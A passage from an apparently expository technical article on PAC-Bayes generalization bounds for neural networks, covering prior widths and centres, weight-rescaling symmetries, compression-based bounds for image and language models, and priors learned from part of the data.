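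A wider prior would shrink the distance term and enlarge the width term. With Q and the prior's centre held fixed, the parts of the divergence that depend on σ_P are

(‖Δ‖² + dσ_Q²)/(2σ_P²) + (d/2) ln σ_P².

Setting the derivative with respect to σ_P² to zero gives the best variance,

σ_P² = σ_Q² + ‖Δ‖²/d,

which is the mean squared distance between a weight drawn from Q and its prior value. Putting it back into the formula cancels everything except a logarithm:

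KL(Q‖P) = (d/2) · ln(1 + ‖Δ‖²/(dσ_Q²)).

In the example the best width is 0.107. It cuts the divergence from 180,000 nats to about 76,300 and the penalty from 1.22 to 0.80, which is no longer vacuous but is still useless. Moving the centre does much more. At a distance of 5 instead of 30, with the width left at 0.05, the divergence is 5,000 nats and the penalty is 0.20. The best width would then save only another 230 nats or so. (A centre learned from part of the data can be closer still.)

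The best prior width, like the best λ in the linear bound, depends on the sample, so a learner has to pick it from a grid fixed before training, which adds a few nats to the complexity term. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, write that there is "no single good choice" of prior variance.

Even at its best width, an isotropic prior, one with the same width for every weight, can give a needlessly large divergence, because the formula for that width depends only on the total distance and not on how the distance is spread over the weights. Suppose that in the example 1,000 weights each moved by about 0.95, which accounts for the whole distance of 30, and the other 99,000 did not move. The divergence from an isotropic prior is still at least 76,300 nats. A prior that draws each weight from a Gaussian of width 0.05 with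 probability 0.99, and from one of width 0.95 with probability 0.01, reduces the divergence to at most about 8,500 nats. About 2,900 of these come from the moved weights and 5,600 from not knowing in advance which weights would move. The penalty falls to 0.27 with the prior's centre unchanged.

### The width fault in trained networks

Vashishtha (2026), in *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes*, measured how much an untuned prior width loosens the bound. The preprint proposes a prior on data distributions and uses Gaussian priors on the weights as a baseline. Vashishtha trained six networks on the 60,000 MNIST images, centred the prior on zero with a width of 1, and looked for the widest posterior that lowered accuracy by at most 3%. For five of the six networks, that posterior width was 0.048.

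With σ_Q = 0.048 and σ_P = 1, the width term is about ln(1/0.048) − 1/2 = 2.54 nats per weight, since σ_Q²/2 is negligible. The table uses this figure, except for the linear classifier, whose posterior width of 0.07 gives 2.16 nats. It leaves out the distance term and adds each network's training error.

| Network | Weights | Bound from the width term alone | Bound in Vashishtha |
|---|---|---|---|
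| Linear classifier | 7,850 | 45.0% | 45.2% |
| Two-layer, fully connected | 101,770 | 148.3% | 148.2% |
| LeNet-5, an early convolutional network | 110,578 | 153.6% | 153.4% |
| Wide convolutional | 390,410 | 288.0% | 287.7% |
| Four-layer, fully connected | 600,970 | 357.9% | 357.5% |
| Deep convolutional | 4,203,522 | 942.9% | 946.8% |

The width term accounts for nearly all of the KL divergence. Even for the largest network, the gap of four percentage points corresponds to about 88,000 of 10.7 million nats, which the distance term could easily supply. The centre hardly matters here because the trained weights are close to zero on the scale of a prior with width 1. The divergence is large because the prior is 21 times as wide as the posterior in each of four million directions.

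The match also suggests that the published figures add the trained network's error, although a PAC-Bayes bound needs the training error of the noisy network. That error could be up to three percentage points higher, which matters little in a bound of 153%.

Vashishtha did not tune the prior width of 1. With the best width, the penalty for LeNet-5 would drop below 1 if the trained weights lay within a distance of about 44 from the prior's centre, or 0.13 per weight. For the network with 4.2 million weights, the distance would have to be at most about 24, or 0.012 per weight, which is a quarter of the noise that the posterior adds. A better width could therefore make the bound non-vacuous for LeNet-5, but the largest network probably needs a better centre as well.

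Priors on weights can give non-vacuous bounds for networks of this size. On a two-class version of MNIST, Dziugaite and Roy obtained a bound of 0.22 for a network with 2.4 million weights, using a prior centred on the random initial weights and a posterior optimised for the bound. The posterior's divergence from the prior was about 8,600 nats, or less than 0.004 per weight. Vashishtha is therefore wrong to draw the stronger conclusion that such priors must fail at this size, and to list Dziugaite and Roy's method as vacuous above a million weights.

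### Why the posterior is narrow

Widening Q to match the prior's width shrinks the width term, but it also adds more noise to the trained weights, which raises the empirical risk r(Q). At a flat minimum, the weights can change considerably before the training error rises, but at a sharp minimum even small changes raise it a lot, so Q must be narrow.

The idea predates its use in PAC-Bayes bounds. Dziugaite and Roy trace it to Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp in 1993 and to Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1997, who put it in terms of description length, where the weights of a sharp minimum take more digits to write down. Similarly, in the Gaussian formula, once σ_Q is well below σ_P, halving σ_Q adds ln 2 nats, or one bit, per weight. For 100,000 weights that is about 69,000 nats, more than half the amount needed to make a bound on 60,000 examples vacuous.

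Alquier works through a case in which the loss changes at most in proportion to the change in the weights. A natural choice for the posterior width is σ_P/√m, where m is the number of training examples, because it keeps the extra error from the noise small as m grows. For d weights, the width term is then roughly (d/2) ln m. With m = 60,000 it is about 5 nats per weight, so the penalty reaches 1 at about 24,000 weights even if the prior's centre is perfect.

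Vashishtha argues that depth makes the problem worse, because a disturbance in an early layer passes through all the later ones. According to a proposition in the preprint, the posterior width of a network with L layers of W units must shrink at least as fast as W^(−(L−1)). The experiments do not show this. The two-layer and four-layer networks had the same posterior width of 0.048, and for four layers of 384 units the proposition's leading term would be about 18 nats per weight instead of 2.54. The proof also looks shaky, because it assumes that each layer amplifies a disturbance by a bounded factor, yet that the whole network amplifies it by at least a multiple of W^(L−1). However, the only posterior widths in the experiments are 0.1, 0.07 and 0.048, which look like points on a coarse grid, so the measurements would have missed a mild effect of depth.

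If every weight in the posterior has the same width, the most sensitive weights limit how large that width can be. John Langford and Rich Caruana, working with tiny networks, gave each weight its own width. They changed one weight at a time and recorded the largest change that raised the training error by no more than, say, one percentage point. This method fails in large networks, where almost any single weight can change a great deal without affecting the error, but changing many at once does affect it. Dziugaite and Roy, who extended this work, instead ran gradient descent on the bound itself, adjusting all the centres and widths together.

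### No noise, infinite divergence

If the posterior has no noise, σ_Q = 0 and ln(σ_P²/σ_Q²) is infinite. A single network has infinite divergence from any smooth prior, even a Gaussian centred exactly on the trained weights. One noiseless weight is enough to make the divergence infinite, so a network pruned by setting some weights to exactly zero, with noise added only to the others, has infinite divergence from a Gaussian prior.

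The divergence approaches infinity slowly, though. With σ_P = 1 and σ_Q = 10^(−7), about the rounding error of a 32-bit number near 1, the width term is 15.6 nats per weight. For 100,000 weights and 60,000 examples, this gives a penalty of 3.6. A bound on an almost noiseless network is therefore vacuous well before the divergence becomes infinite. Certifying the noiseless network requires a further argument or a discrete prior.

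### One function, many sets of weights

A network's risk depends only on the function it computes, but the Gaussian formula for the divergence depends on distances between weights. Two networks with different weights can make identical predictions, so their divergences can differ enormously.

Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, illustrate this with a network that has one hidden unit and two weights, f(x) = w₂ · max(w₁x, 0). The unit is a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying w₁ by a positive number λ and dividing w₂ by λ leaves f unchanged. Suppose the prior has centre zero and width 1, both weights equal 1, and the posterior's width for each weight is the size of that weight. The divergence after rescaling is then

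λ² + 1/λ² − 1.

The KL divergence is 1 nat at a rescaling factor of λ = 1, 99 nats at λ = 10 and 9,999 nats at λ = 100, even though the noisy network behaves identically in all three cases.

One can avoid this problem because the theorem holds for all posteriors simultaneously. A rescaled posterior has the same empirical risk and the same true risk as the original, so after training one can choose the rescaling with the smallest divergence without adding a penalty to the bound.

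For a large network this means choosing one factor for each hidden unit. Rouchouse and colleagues show that, for a Gaussian prior centred on zero, the divergence is a strictly convex function of the logarithms of these factors, so it has only one minimum. Their algorithm finds it by adjusting one unit's factor at a time with an explicit formula. If a unit has as many incoming as outgoing weights, the formula gives both groups the same expected sum of squares.

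Comparing the distributions that Q and P induce on functions could give a smaller divergence. By the data-processing inequality, this divergence never exceeds the one between weights, but nobody knows how to compute it for a real network. Rouchouse and colleagues consider an intermediate description of a network, made up of the product of the weights along each path from input to output and the sign of every weight. All rescaled copies of a network share this description. Nobody knows how to compute the divergence between the distributions of this description either, because a product of Gaussian weights is not Gaussian and paths that share a weight are not independent. The best rescaling gives a computable upper limit on it.

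In their MNIST experiments, Rouchouse and colleagues trained fully connected networks with between 25,000 and 1.5 million weights on 55,000 images. The prior had centre zero and width 1, and the posterior had width 0.03. They also trained a convolutional network with 5.2 million weights on 50,000 images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and tried many random pairs of widths. Rescaling typically divided the divergence by about four. Since the penalty depends on the square root of the divergence, this roughly halved the bounds and made some vacuous ones non-vacuous. A fourfold reduction cannot be enough for the largest MNIST networks. With widths of 0.03 and 1, the divergence is 3 nats per weight, or 4.5 million nats for 1.5 million weights, and a quarter of that is still ten times the amount that makes the bound vacuous.

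Some of this gain may have little to do with symmetry. In an MNIST network with one hidden layer, each hidden unit has 784 incoming weights and 10 outgoing ones, and rescaling can narrow the prior on the incoming weights only by widening it on the outgoing ones. If the incoming weights have a typical size of 0.05 and the outgoing ones 0.1, the best rescaling factor reduces the prior's width on the incoming weights from 1 to about 0.06, and the divergence falls about fourfold, as in the experiments. But using a prior of width 0.06 for all the weights would do at least as well. A fair test would compare the rescaled bound with one whose prior width had already been tuned. The advantage of rescaling is that it can adjust thousands of widths without a grid search.

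Dziugaite and Roy suggest that the true bounds for their networks might be substantially smaller if they accounted for symmetries such as the exchange of hidden units, which are more numerous in larger networks. In a layer of 600 units, accounting for that symmetry can reduce the divergence by at most ln(600!) ≈ 3,200 nats. That is small compared with the 280,000 nats of Vashishtha's LeNet-5, but it would matter for a predictor with a divergence of 5,000 nats. The reduction also requires a prior that treats the units alike, and a prior centred on one random initialisation does not.

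Coordinates can be wrong in a simpler way when weights compensate for one another. Suppose the error depends on w₁ + w₂ but not on w₁ − w₂, and noise in (w₁ + w₂)/√2 must have a standard deviation of at most 0.01. A posterior with independent weights has to give both a width of about 0.01, which adds 8.2 nats to the KL divergence from a prior of width 1. A posterior with correlated weights can be narrow along the sum and as wide as the prior along the difference, which adds only 4.1 nats. Dziugaite and Roy note that strong dependence between weights limits their posterior in this way, and propose giving small groups of dependent weights a joint covariance.

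### More data moves the weights further

The divergence usually grows with m, partly because the trained weights move further from where they started. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, trained fully connected networks with 1,024 units per layer on MNIST samples of different sizes. To make the runs comparable, they stopped each one when the network classified 99% of its training images correctly by a fixed margin. The test error fell in proportion to m^(−0.43), while the distance from the initial weights grew at least as fast as m^0.4.

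They used stochastic gradient descent on one image at a time, which adds a lot of noise to training, and a loss whose minimum lies at infinitely large weights. Neither feature fully explains the result. With a squared-error loss, which has a minimum at a finite distance, the distance still grew as about m^0.35. Batch size did affect the existing generalization bounds they tested, which grew as m^0.68 with one image at a time but fell with batches of 32, though only as m^(−0.23). *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) also treats growth of this distance with the training set as typical.

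Nagarajan and Kolter's rising bounds include both the distance and the product of the layers' spectral norms. A layer's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch its input, and the product of these norms grew roughly in proportion to m. The PAC-Bayes penalty for a Gaussian prior has no such product, so it does not have to rise. With a fixed prior width, a distance growing as m^0.4 makes the distance term grow as m^0.8. After division by 2m and a square root, the penalty falls as m^(−0.1), so halving it would take about a thousand times as much data.

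More data helps a badly centred prior mainly if the prior is also widened. Suppose the invented network whose prior centre was 30 away has 600,000 examples instead of 60,000. If the distance grows as m^0.4, it becomes 75. With the prior's width fixed at 0.05, the divergence rises from 180,000 nats to 1.14 million, and the penalty only falls from 1.22 to 0.97. With the best width for each sample size, the divergence roughly doubles, from 76,300 to 158,000, and the penalty falls from 0.80 to 0.36. This assumes that the posterior can keep its width of 0.05, which the distance measurements don't establish.

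A better fixed centre would not stop the distance from growing with m. Nagarajan and Kolter also trained pairs of networks from the same initial weights on two independent samples, and the distance between the two trained networks grew with m much as the distance from initialisation did. If two trained networks are a distance D apart, any centre fixed in advance is at least D/2 from one of them. Even when only the order of the training images changed, the networks ended up further apart as m grew, so part of the movement is noise from the training procedure.

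Nagarajan and Kolter also found the same test error all along the straight line between the two sets of trained weights in such a pair. The region of low-error weights that training reaches is therefore wide in at least some directions, and it widens with more data. An isotropic Gaussian posterior cannot take advantage of this, because it has the same width in every direction and must be narrow enough for the sensitive ones.

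## Priors fixed before training: initialisation, width grids and short descriptions

A prior must be independent of the examples used to compute the bound, but it may depend on anything else, such as a network's random initial weights or a model trained on other data. So there are many ways to bring the prior closer to the trained network without using the training set.

### Centring the prior on the initial weights

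Training starts from random weights drawn before the program reads any example. Dziugaite and Roy centred their prior on these weights instead of on zero, and report much better bounds as a result.

A rough calculation shows why. Their network with one hidden layer of 600 units has 471,000 weights, whose initial values have a standard deviation of about 0.035. Suppose that the posterior has a width of 0.05 and that training has not moved the weights at all. The divergence from a prior of the same width centred on the initial weights is then zero. From a prior centred on zero it is about 95,000 nats, even at the best prior width. With 55,000 training examples, the penalty would be 0.93 before the network had learned anything. (An optimiser can avoid part of this by shrinking weights that the network does not need.)

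Dziugaite and Roy explain the gain by the symmetry between hidden units. The initial weights pick out one arrangement of the units, and Dziugaite and Roy expect training to preserve most of it.

### What a grid of widths costs

Choosing the prior's width from a grid adds little to the divergence. Dziugaite and Roy allow the variances 0.1·e^(−j/100) for j = 1, 2, 3, … and give the jth variance a share 6/(π²j²) of the failure probability δ, so that the shares sum to 1. Choosing the jth variance then adds ln(π²j²/6) nats to the divergence. Their optimisation starts from a variance of e^(−6), or a width of 0.05, where j is about 370 and the grid adds 12.3 nats. Neighbouring widths differ by only half a per cent, so rounding to the grid barely changes the bound.

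Choosing from a finite list of N priors adds at most ln N to the KL divergence in the bound. Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018) prove this in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* by averaging the N priors into one. The average gives any set of hypotheses at least 1/N of the probability that each prior on the list gives it, so ln(Q/P) rises by at most ln N.

The method works only when there are few numbers to choose. Choosing a width for each of 30 layers from 100 values adds 138 nats to the bound's complexity term, while choosing between just two widths for each of 471,000 weights adds 326,000.

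### Dziugaite and Roy's bounds on MNIST

Langford and Caruana computed PAC-Bayes bounds in 2001 for networks with two hidden units and several hundred training examples. Dziugaite and Roy adopted their separate posterior width for each weight, their Gaussian prior with a single width, and the grid for choosing that width.

They sorted the MNIST digits into two classes, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9, and trained fully connected networks on 55,000 images until the networks made almost no training errors. They then adjusted the posterior's centre, its widths and the prior's width for another 200,000 steps to lower the bound. The error rate has no useful gradient, so they replaced it in the objective with a smooth loss that is never smaller than the error. They also used the square-root form of the bound, because the kl form is almost flat where the bound is close to 1.

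For the final certificate they went back to the kl form. The average training error over Q cannot be computed exactly, so they estimated it from 150,000 noisy networks and added a margin for sampling error. The certificates hold with probability 96.5%. The table gives results for four of their six networks and for the run on random labels.

| Units in each hidden layer | Weights | KL in nats | Training error, noisy network | Test error, noisy network | Bound |
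|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 471,000 | 5,144 | 0.028 | 0.034 | 0.161 |
| 300, 300 | 326,000 | 5,791 | 0.027 | 0.034 | 0.170 |
| 600, 600, 600 | 1,193,000 | 7,861 | 0.027 | 0.032 | 0.201 |
| 1,200, 1,200 | 2,384,000 | 8,558 | 0.029 | 0.035 | 0.223 |
| 600, random labels | 472,000 | 201,131 | 0.112 | 0.503 | 1.352 |

From the first row to the fourth, the number of weights grows fivefold but the divergence grows by only two-thirds. The bounds are still five to six times the measured test error. The noise also increases the test error, since the ordinary trained networks misclassified only 1.3% to 1.8% of the test images.

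For the last row, Dziugaite and Roy replaced the labels with coin flips and trained for six times as long, until the network had memorised nearly all of them. The published figure of 1.352 is the penalty without the training error. The noisy network has a risk of about 1/2 and a training error of 0.112, so by the kl form its divergence must be at least about 19,000 nats under almost any prior. The optimiser ended up with ten times that. Returning to the prior would have given a much lower bound, because the prior has a training error of about 1/2 and a divergence of zero. Dziugaite and Roy had hoped for a result close to this.

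The prior was the same for the real and the random labels. The weights had to move much further to fit the random labels, so a Gaussian centred on the random initialisation already favours the real labels to some extent.

### A description of b bits costs b ln 2 nats

A prior can also favour networks that have short descriptions. Suppose that someone fixes a code before seeing the data, in which each hypothesis has its own string of bits and no string is the beginning of another. The numbers 2^(−b), where b is the length of a string, then add up to at most 1. They can serve as prior probabilities, and the divergence for a single hypothesis with a description of b bits is

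ln(1/P(h)) = b ln 2 ≈ 0.69 b nats.

Ordinary compressed files are not prefix-free, meaning one file can be the beginning of another, so the description must also include its own length. Zhou and colleagues suggest a uniform prior over all lengths up to 2^72 bits, which adds about 50 nats to the KL term.

The square-root penalty is then about 0.59√(b/m), where b/m is the number of bits per training example. On the 60,000 MNIST training images, a penalty of 0.1 requires a description of about 1,700 bits, or 216 bytes.

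A longer description can lower the training error, but at a penalty of 0.1, the formula implies that each extra bit must correct at least 1.7 training examples to improve the bound. A rule that corrects many examples at once can achieve this, but memorising exceptions one by one cannot, because identifying each exception takes several bits.

Zhou and colleagues took a convolutional network with 431,000 weights, removed all but 1.5% of them, and rounded the rest to 16 values, which gave a file of 8.1 KiB. An exact description wastes bits if small random changes to the weights do not matter, so they used the network's tolerance to noise to reduce the size further. Their posterior adds Gaussian noise to the remaining weights, and their prior mixes all the ways of assigning the 16 values to them. Where the noise blurs neighbouring values, several assignments contribute to the probability of the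 same noisy network. This brought the effective size down to 6.23 KiB, or about 35,000 nats, and the error bound to 46%, compared with 90% error for random guessing among ten digits.

They also obtained the first non-vacuous bound for ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. A small network called MobileNet, compressed to an effective size of 350 KiB, classified 65% of the training images correctly. Its error bound was 96.5%, so the certificate guarantees an accuracy of only 3.5%, though guessing would achieve 0.1%. An effective size of 30 KiB would give a sharp bound, according to Zhou and colleagues, for a network with 90% training and 70% test accuracy. (The kl form gives an error of at most about 32% for those figures.)

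The same group tested whether networks that overfit are harder to compress. They trained a 56-layer network on CIFAR-10 with varying shares of random labels. Every version kept its training accuracy after losing half its weights. With further pruning, the networks trained on more random labels lost training accuracy sooner.

### Descriptions of language models

A network can be trained to have a short description from the start, instead of being compressed afterwards. Sanae Lotfi and co-workers did this for image networks in 2022. They wrote the weights as θ₀ + Pw, where θ₀ is the random initialisation, P is a fixed random matrix and w is a much shorter vector that training adjusts. A random seed fixed in advance produces θ₀ and P, so the description only has to contain w. They rounded the entries of w to a few values and encoded them with arithmetic coding, which uses fewer bits for common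 values. The resulting prior is centred at the initial weights and favours networks with short descriptions.

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) extended the method to OpenAI's GPT-2 language model design in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*. They trained it from scratch on more than nine billion tokens (words or word fragments) of web text. Tokens in the same document depend on one another, so the team counted each document as one example, giving roughly eight million examples. The vector w had at most 200,000 entries with 17 possible values each, so its description took at most about 100 KiB.

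For the version with 124 million weights, the bound on next-token prediction error was 96.4%, compared with 99.99% for guessing. Versions with up to 849 million weights had bounds between 96.0% and 96.7%. The bound for the ordinary, uncompressed model was vacuous.

The compressed model was much worse than the ordinary one. It needed 10.5 bits per token on new text, compared with 4.35 for the ordinary model and 15.6 for uniform guessing, and it often wrote ungrammatical sentences.

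Centring the prior on better weights can make the bound much tighter. In another experiment, Lotfi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on two yes-or-no language tasks, changing only 30,000 numbers. The error bounds were 35% and 39% when they started from pretrained weights, but 72% and 53% from random weights, both worse than the 50% error of guessing. Pretraining had moved the prior's centre to a region where a short description of the change was enough to fit the tasks.

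Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, increased the sample size by counting tokens instead of documents. Tokens are not independent, but subtracting from each token's loss its expected value given the preceding text leaves a remainder whose mean, given that text, is zero. Azuma's inequality, which is much like Hoeffding's, applies to sequences of such remainders. With 1.2 trillion tokens, the description of a model can then be gigabytes long without making the bound vacuous.

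This allowed bounds for models in practical use. Lotfi and colleagues bounded the next-token error of published versions of Meta's LLaMA2 models that had been compressed to two bits per weight without retraining. The bounds were 47.5% for the model with 7 billion weights and 58.3% for the one with 70 billion. At two bits per weight, the penalties are about 6 and 20 percentage points respectively, which leaves training errors of roughly 41% and 38%, so the larger model predicts better but has the weaker bound.

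The guarantee applies only to new draws of the next token after contexts that already occur in the sample, not to new contexts. Lotfi and colleagues reply that the next token is often hard to predict even in a known context, so memorising the sample would not be enough. They also find that the quantity they bound has a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on other tasks, though only across a handful of GPT-2 sizes.

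Zhu, Alur and Kang give the newest compression bounds in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (July 2026). They start from Qwen3.5-4B, an open language model with about four billion weights, and train it further by reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and writing database queries. The prior is centred on the pretrained model, and the update consists of 3,984 numbers, each rounded to one of five values. Describing the update takes between 3,426 and 7,987 bits, under a kilobyte. Four of these bits record the choice among ten rounding schemes, which is another small grid.

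Such a small update is hard to train directly, so Zhu and colleagues first trained a teacher with a much larger update and then trained the small one to imitate it. The bound depends only on the final model's description and training accuracy, so the teacher adds nothing to the penalty. Without the teacher, the guaranteed accuracy was 15% lower on average.

On all four tasks, the guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 percentage points below the measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the original model's accuracy. The code lengths account for the gaps between guaranteed and measured accuracy. For mathematics, with 456,285 problems and 7,726 bits, the formula gives a gap of 10.9 points. For database queries, with 2.5 million examples and 7,987 bits, it gives 6.0 points. About 2.2 points of each gap arise only because Zhu and colleagues measured accuracy on a subsample of 4,096 problems.

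| Model | Examples | Description | Bits per example | Published error bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, MNIST (Zhou and colleagues) | 60,000 images | 6.23 KiB | 0.85 | 46% |
| MobileNet, ImageNet (Zhou and colleagues) | 1.2 million images | 350 KiB | 2.4 | 96.5% |
| GPT-2, 124 million weights (Lotfi and colleagues) | about 8 million documents | at most 100 KiB | at most 0.1 | 96.4% |
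| LLaMA2, 7 billion weights (Lotfi and colleagues) | 1.2 trillion tokens | about 1.6 GiB | 0.012 | 47.5% |
| LLaMA2, 70 billion weights (Lotfi and colleagues) | 1.2 trillion tokens | about 16 GiB | 0.12 | 58.3% |
| Update to Qwen3.5-4B, four tasks (Zhu and colleagues) | 438,908 to 2,544,390 problems | 3,426 to 7,987 bits | 0.003 to 0.017 | 6 to 11 points above measured error |

The number of weights affects these results mainly through the length of the description. GPT-2 has a small penalty, but its bound is high because the compressed model predicts badly. MobileNet fits its data well, but its description is too long.

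### A language model as a prior over prompts

A prompt is a short description, and its prior probability can be the probability that a language model assigns to its text after some introductory text, which may be empty. Victor Akinwande and co-workers introduced this idea in 2023 and, using large data sets, obtained bounds that were often within a few percentage points of the test error. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* applies the idea to small data sets.

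The handwritten prompt "Does this input contain hate speech?" has about seven tokens, so a uniform prior over a vocabulary of 50,000 gives a divergence of about 76 nats. With Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash as the prior and an empty introduction, the divergence is 39.6 nats. It falls to 26.9 nats with an introduction that mentions the task is to detect hate speech, which uses knowledge of the task but none of the labelled examples.

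The experiment used ETHOS, a set of online comments labelled as hate speech or not. An automatic search looked for the prompt with the lowest bound at 90% confidence, using at most 160 examples. With the empty introduction, the search found "Is this message hateful or discriminatory?", which had a divergence of 44.5 nats and a bound of 0.88, or 0.73 when adjusted to the same sample size. With the informative introduction, it found "Is this hate speech?", which had a divergence of 17.4 nats and a bound of 0.47. Both prompts had a training error of 13%. When the search optimised accuracy alone, it found a longer prompt with a training error of 9%, a divergence of 83 nats and a vacuous bound of 1.63. Its test error was 14%, against 11% for "Is this hate speech?", but the confidence intervals overlap.

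The published bounds seem too low for the stated sample size. With 160 examples and 17.4 nats, the paper's formula gives 0.61 instead of the published 0.47. The tighter kl form gives 0.37 for the informative prior and 0.51 for the empty introduction, so the informative prior still gives the lower bound, and only its bound is better than guessing.

A bound for a prompt written without looking at the data does not need a prior over prompts. If the handwritten prompt gets 20% of 160 examples wrong, Hoeffding's inequality alone bounds its true error by 0.28. The language model's prior helps only when a search has fitted the prompt to the examples, and here the search reduced the test error by at most a few percentage points.

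### What these priors cost

All of these priors favour predictors close to something available beforehand, whether initial weights, a pretrained model or ordinary text. The learner has to stay close to it, which usually raises the training error. Dziugaite and Roy's noisy networks had a training error of about 3%, while the originals had almost none. Zhu and colleagues' small updates retained 84% to 97% of the teacher's accuracy. On three of the four tasks, accuracy fell by 6 to 11 points, about as much as the penalty for the description.

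The bound also covers only the predictor with the short description or added noise. The bound for the compressed GPT-2 does not limit the error of the ordinary GPT-2, which is the better model. The LLaMA2 bounds come closest to avoiding this problem, because people use two-bit versions of those models.

If the data used to pretrain the prior's centre included the examples in the bound, the prior is not independent of them and the guarantee fails. The mathematics problems in Zhu and colleagues' experiment come from public collections older than Qwen3.5, and ETHOS is older than Gemini 2.0, so both could overlap with the pretraining data. Zhu and colleagues do not list this among their limitations. The LLaMA2 bounds avoid the problem because their description contains every weight of the model and the code does not depend on any pretrained network.

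## Priors learned from part of the data

The training examples are the best source of information about where training will end. A learner may build the prior from some of them, as long as it computes the bound only on the rest. *Recursive PAC-Bayes* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) credits the method to Amiran Ambroladze, Emilio Parrado-Hernández and John Shawe-Taylor in 2007, although Matthias Seeger had split a sample in this way in 2002.

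The learner sets aside a share α of the m examples and trains the prior on them, typically by centring a Gaussian on the weights of a network trained on that share alone. It may then train the posterior on all m examples. The bound uses only the n = (1−α)m examples that played no part in the prior. If r′(Q) is the average loss on those n examples, the kl form becomes

kl(r′(Q)‖R(Q)) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / n.

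This is valid because, given the first share, the prior is fixed and the other examples are still independent draws from D. The posterior may depend on every example because the theorem holds for all posteriors simultaneously.

The loss in the bound must be averaged only over the examples not used to learn the prior. Suppose the labels are coin flips and the prior memorises 90% of them. If Q = P, the divergence is zero, and the average loss over all m examples is about 0.05 because the predictor guesses only on the last tenth. The formula would then give a risk bound of little more than 0.05 for a predictor that is wrong half the time. The average loss on the last tenth alone is about 1/2, which matches the true risk.

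### What the split costs

For the hypothetical network with 100,000 weights and widths of 0.05, a prior centred 30 away from the trained weights gave a divergence of 180,000 nats and a penalty of 1.22. A prior trained on half the data might be only 1.5 away. The divergence is then 1.5²/0.005 = 450 nats, and with 30,000 examples left for the bound, the penalty is √(450/60,000) ≈ 0.09. At zero training error, the kl form bounds the error at about 0.015.

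A larger α usually brings the prior closer but leaves fewer examples for the bound. When the widths match, the penalty depends on the squared distance divided by the number of examples left. Using half the data for the prior therefore helps only if it shortens the distance by a factor of more than √2, and using 90% helps only if the factor is more than about 3.2. Starting from a distance of 30, both conditions are easy to meet. They become harder to meet as the prior improves, because the logarithmic term also matters more when few examples remain. The table shows this for the same network, at δ = 0.05.

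| Share of data in the prior | Examples left for the bound | Penalty if Q equals P | Largest distance that keeps the penalty at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60,000 | 0.009 | 2.4 |
| 50% | 30,000 | 0.012 | 1.7 |
| 90% | 6,000 | 0.026 | 0.75 |
| 99% | 600 | 0.076 | 0.16 |

Splitting the data to learn a prior does not always give a better result. According to Wu and colleagues, experiments by Ambroladze's group in 2007 and by Zakaria Mhammedi and co-workers in 2019 included many cases in which an uninformed prior, with all the data used in the bound, did better.

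### The best prior that ignores the sample

A prior may depend on the data distribution D, because only dependence on the sample breaks the proof. Nobody knows D in practice, but it is useful to ask which prior we would choose if we did. John Langford and Avrim Blum were the first to ask this, in 2003.

Fix a learning rule that turns each sample S into a posterior Q(S), and let P* = E[Q(S)] be the average of these posteriors over all possible samples. For any prior P,

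ln(Q/P) = ln(Q/P*) + ln(P*/P).

Now average both sides over hypotheses drawn from Q(S) and then over samples. The last logarithm does not involve S, and a hypothesis drawn from Q(S) for a random S has the distribution P*, so the last term averages to KL(P*‖P). This gives

E[KL(Q(S)‖P)] = E[KL(Q(S)‖P*)] + KL(P*‖P).

The second term is never negative and is zero only if P equals P*. So P*, the oracle prior, has the smallest expected divergence of all priors that don't depend on the sample.

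For example, suppose that half of all samples lead the learner to hypothesis A and the other half to hypothesis B. The oracle prior P* gives each a probability of 1/2, and the divergence is always ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats. A prior P that gives A a probability of 0.9 and B a probability of 0.1 has a divergence of 0.11 nats when the learner picks A and 2.30 when it picks B, or 1.20 on average. This average is 0.51 nats higher than the oracle prior's, and the difference is KL(P*‖P).

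The first term on the right of the identity is the mutual information I(W; S) between the sample S and a hypothesis W drawn from Q(S). Mutual information measures how much two random quantities reveal about each other, and is defined as the KL divergence between their joint distribution and the distribution they would have if they were independent. Since W has the distribution Q(S) when S is known and P* when it is not, I(W; S) equals E[KL(Q(S)‖P*)]. A learner whose output reveals a lot about its sample therefore has a large expected divergence from every prior that ignores the sample.

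The same holds for Gaussians. If the widths are fixed, the best centre for the prior is the average of the trained weights over samples, and the expected squared distance from it is the variance of the trained weights. If two runs of the hypothetical network on independent samples typically end up 30 apart, their expected squared distance from the average is half of 30², or 450. The distance term is then 90,000 nats and the penalty 0.87, even though the prior's centre is the best possible given full knowledge of D.

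### When some examples matter more than others

Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Data in PAC-Bayes Bounds*, showed that a prior built from part of the sample can beat the oracle prior. Their analysis uses a linear bound, which holds for any β between 0 and 1 chosen in advance:

R(Q) ≤ r(Q)/β + (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ)) / (2β(1−β)m).

Because the divergence enters linearly, the oracle prior minimises the expected value of this bound among priors that ignore the sample. (For the square-root form, it only minimises an upper limit on the expected value.)

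Let S₁ be the first αm examples and S₂ the rest. The best prior that may depend on S₁ is the average of Q(S) over all samples that begin with S₁. Its expected divergence is I(W; S₂ | S₁), the information that the output carries about S₂ when S₁ is already known. By the chain rule for mutual information,

I(W; S) = I(W; S₁) + I(W; S₂ | S₁).

The split lowers the divergence per example if I(W; S₂ | S₁)/((1−α)m) is less than I(W; S)/m, which is the same as

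I(W; S₁) > α · I(W; S).

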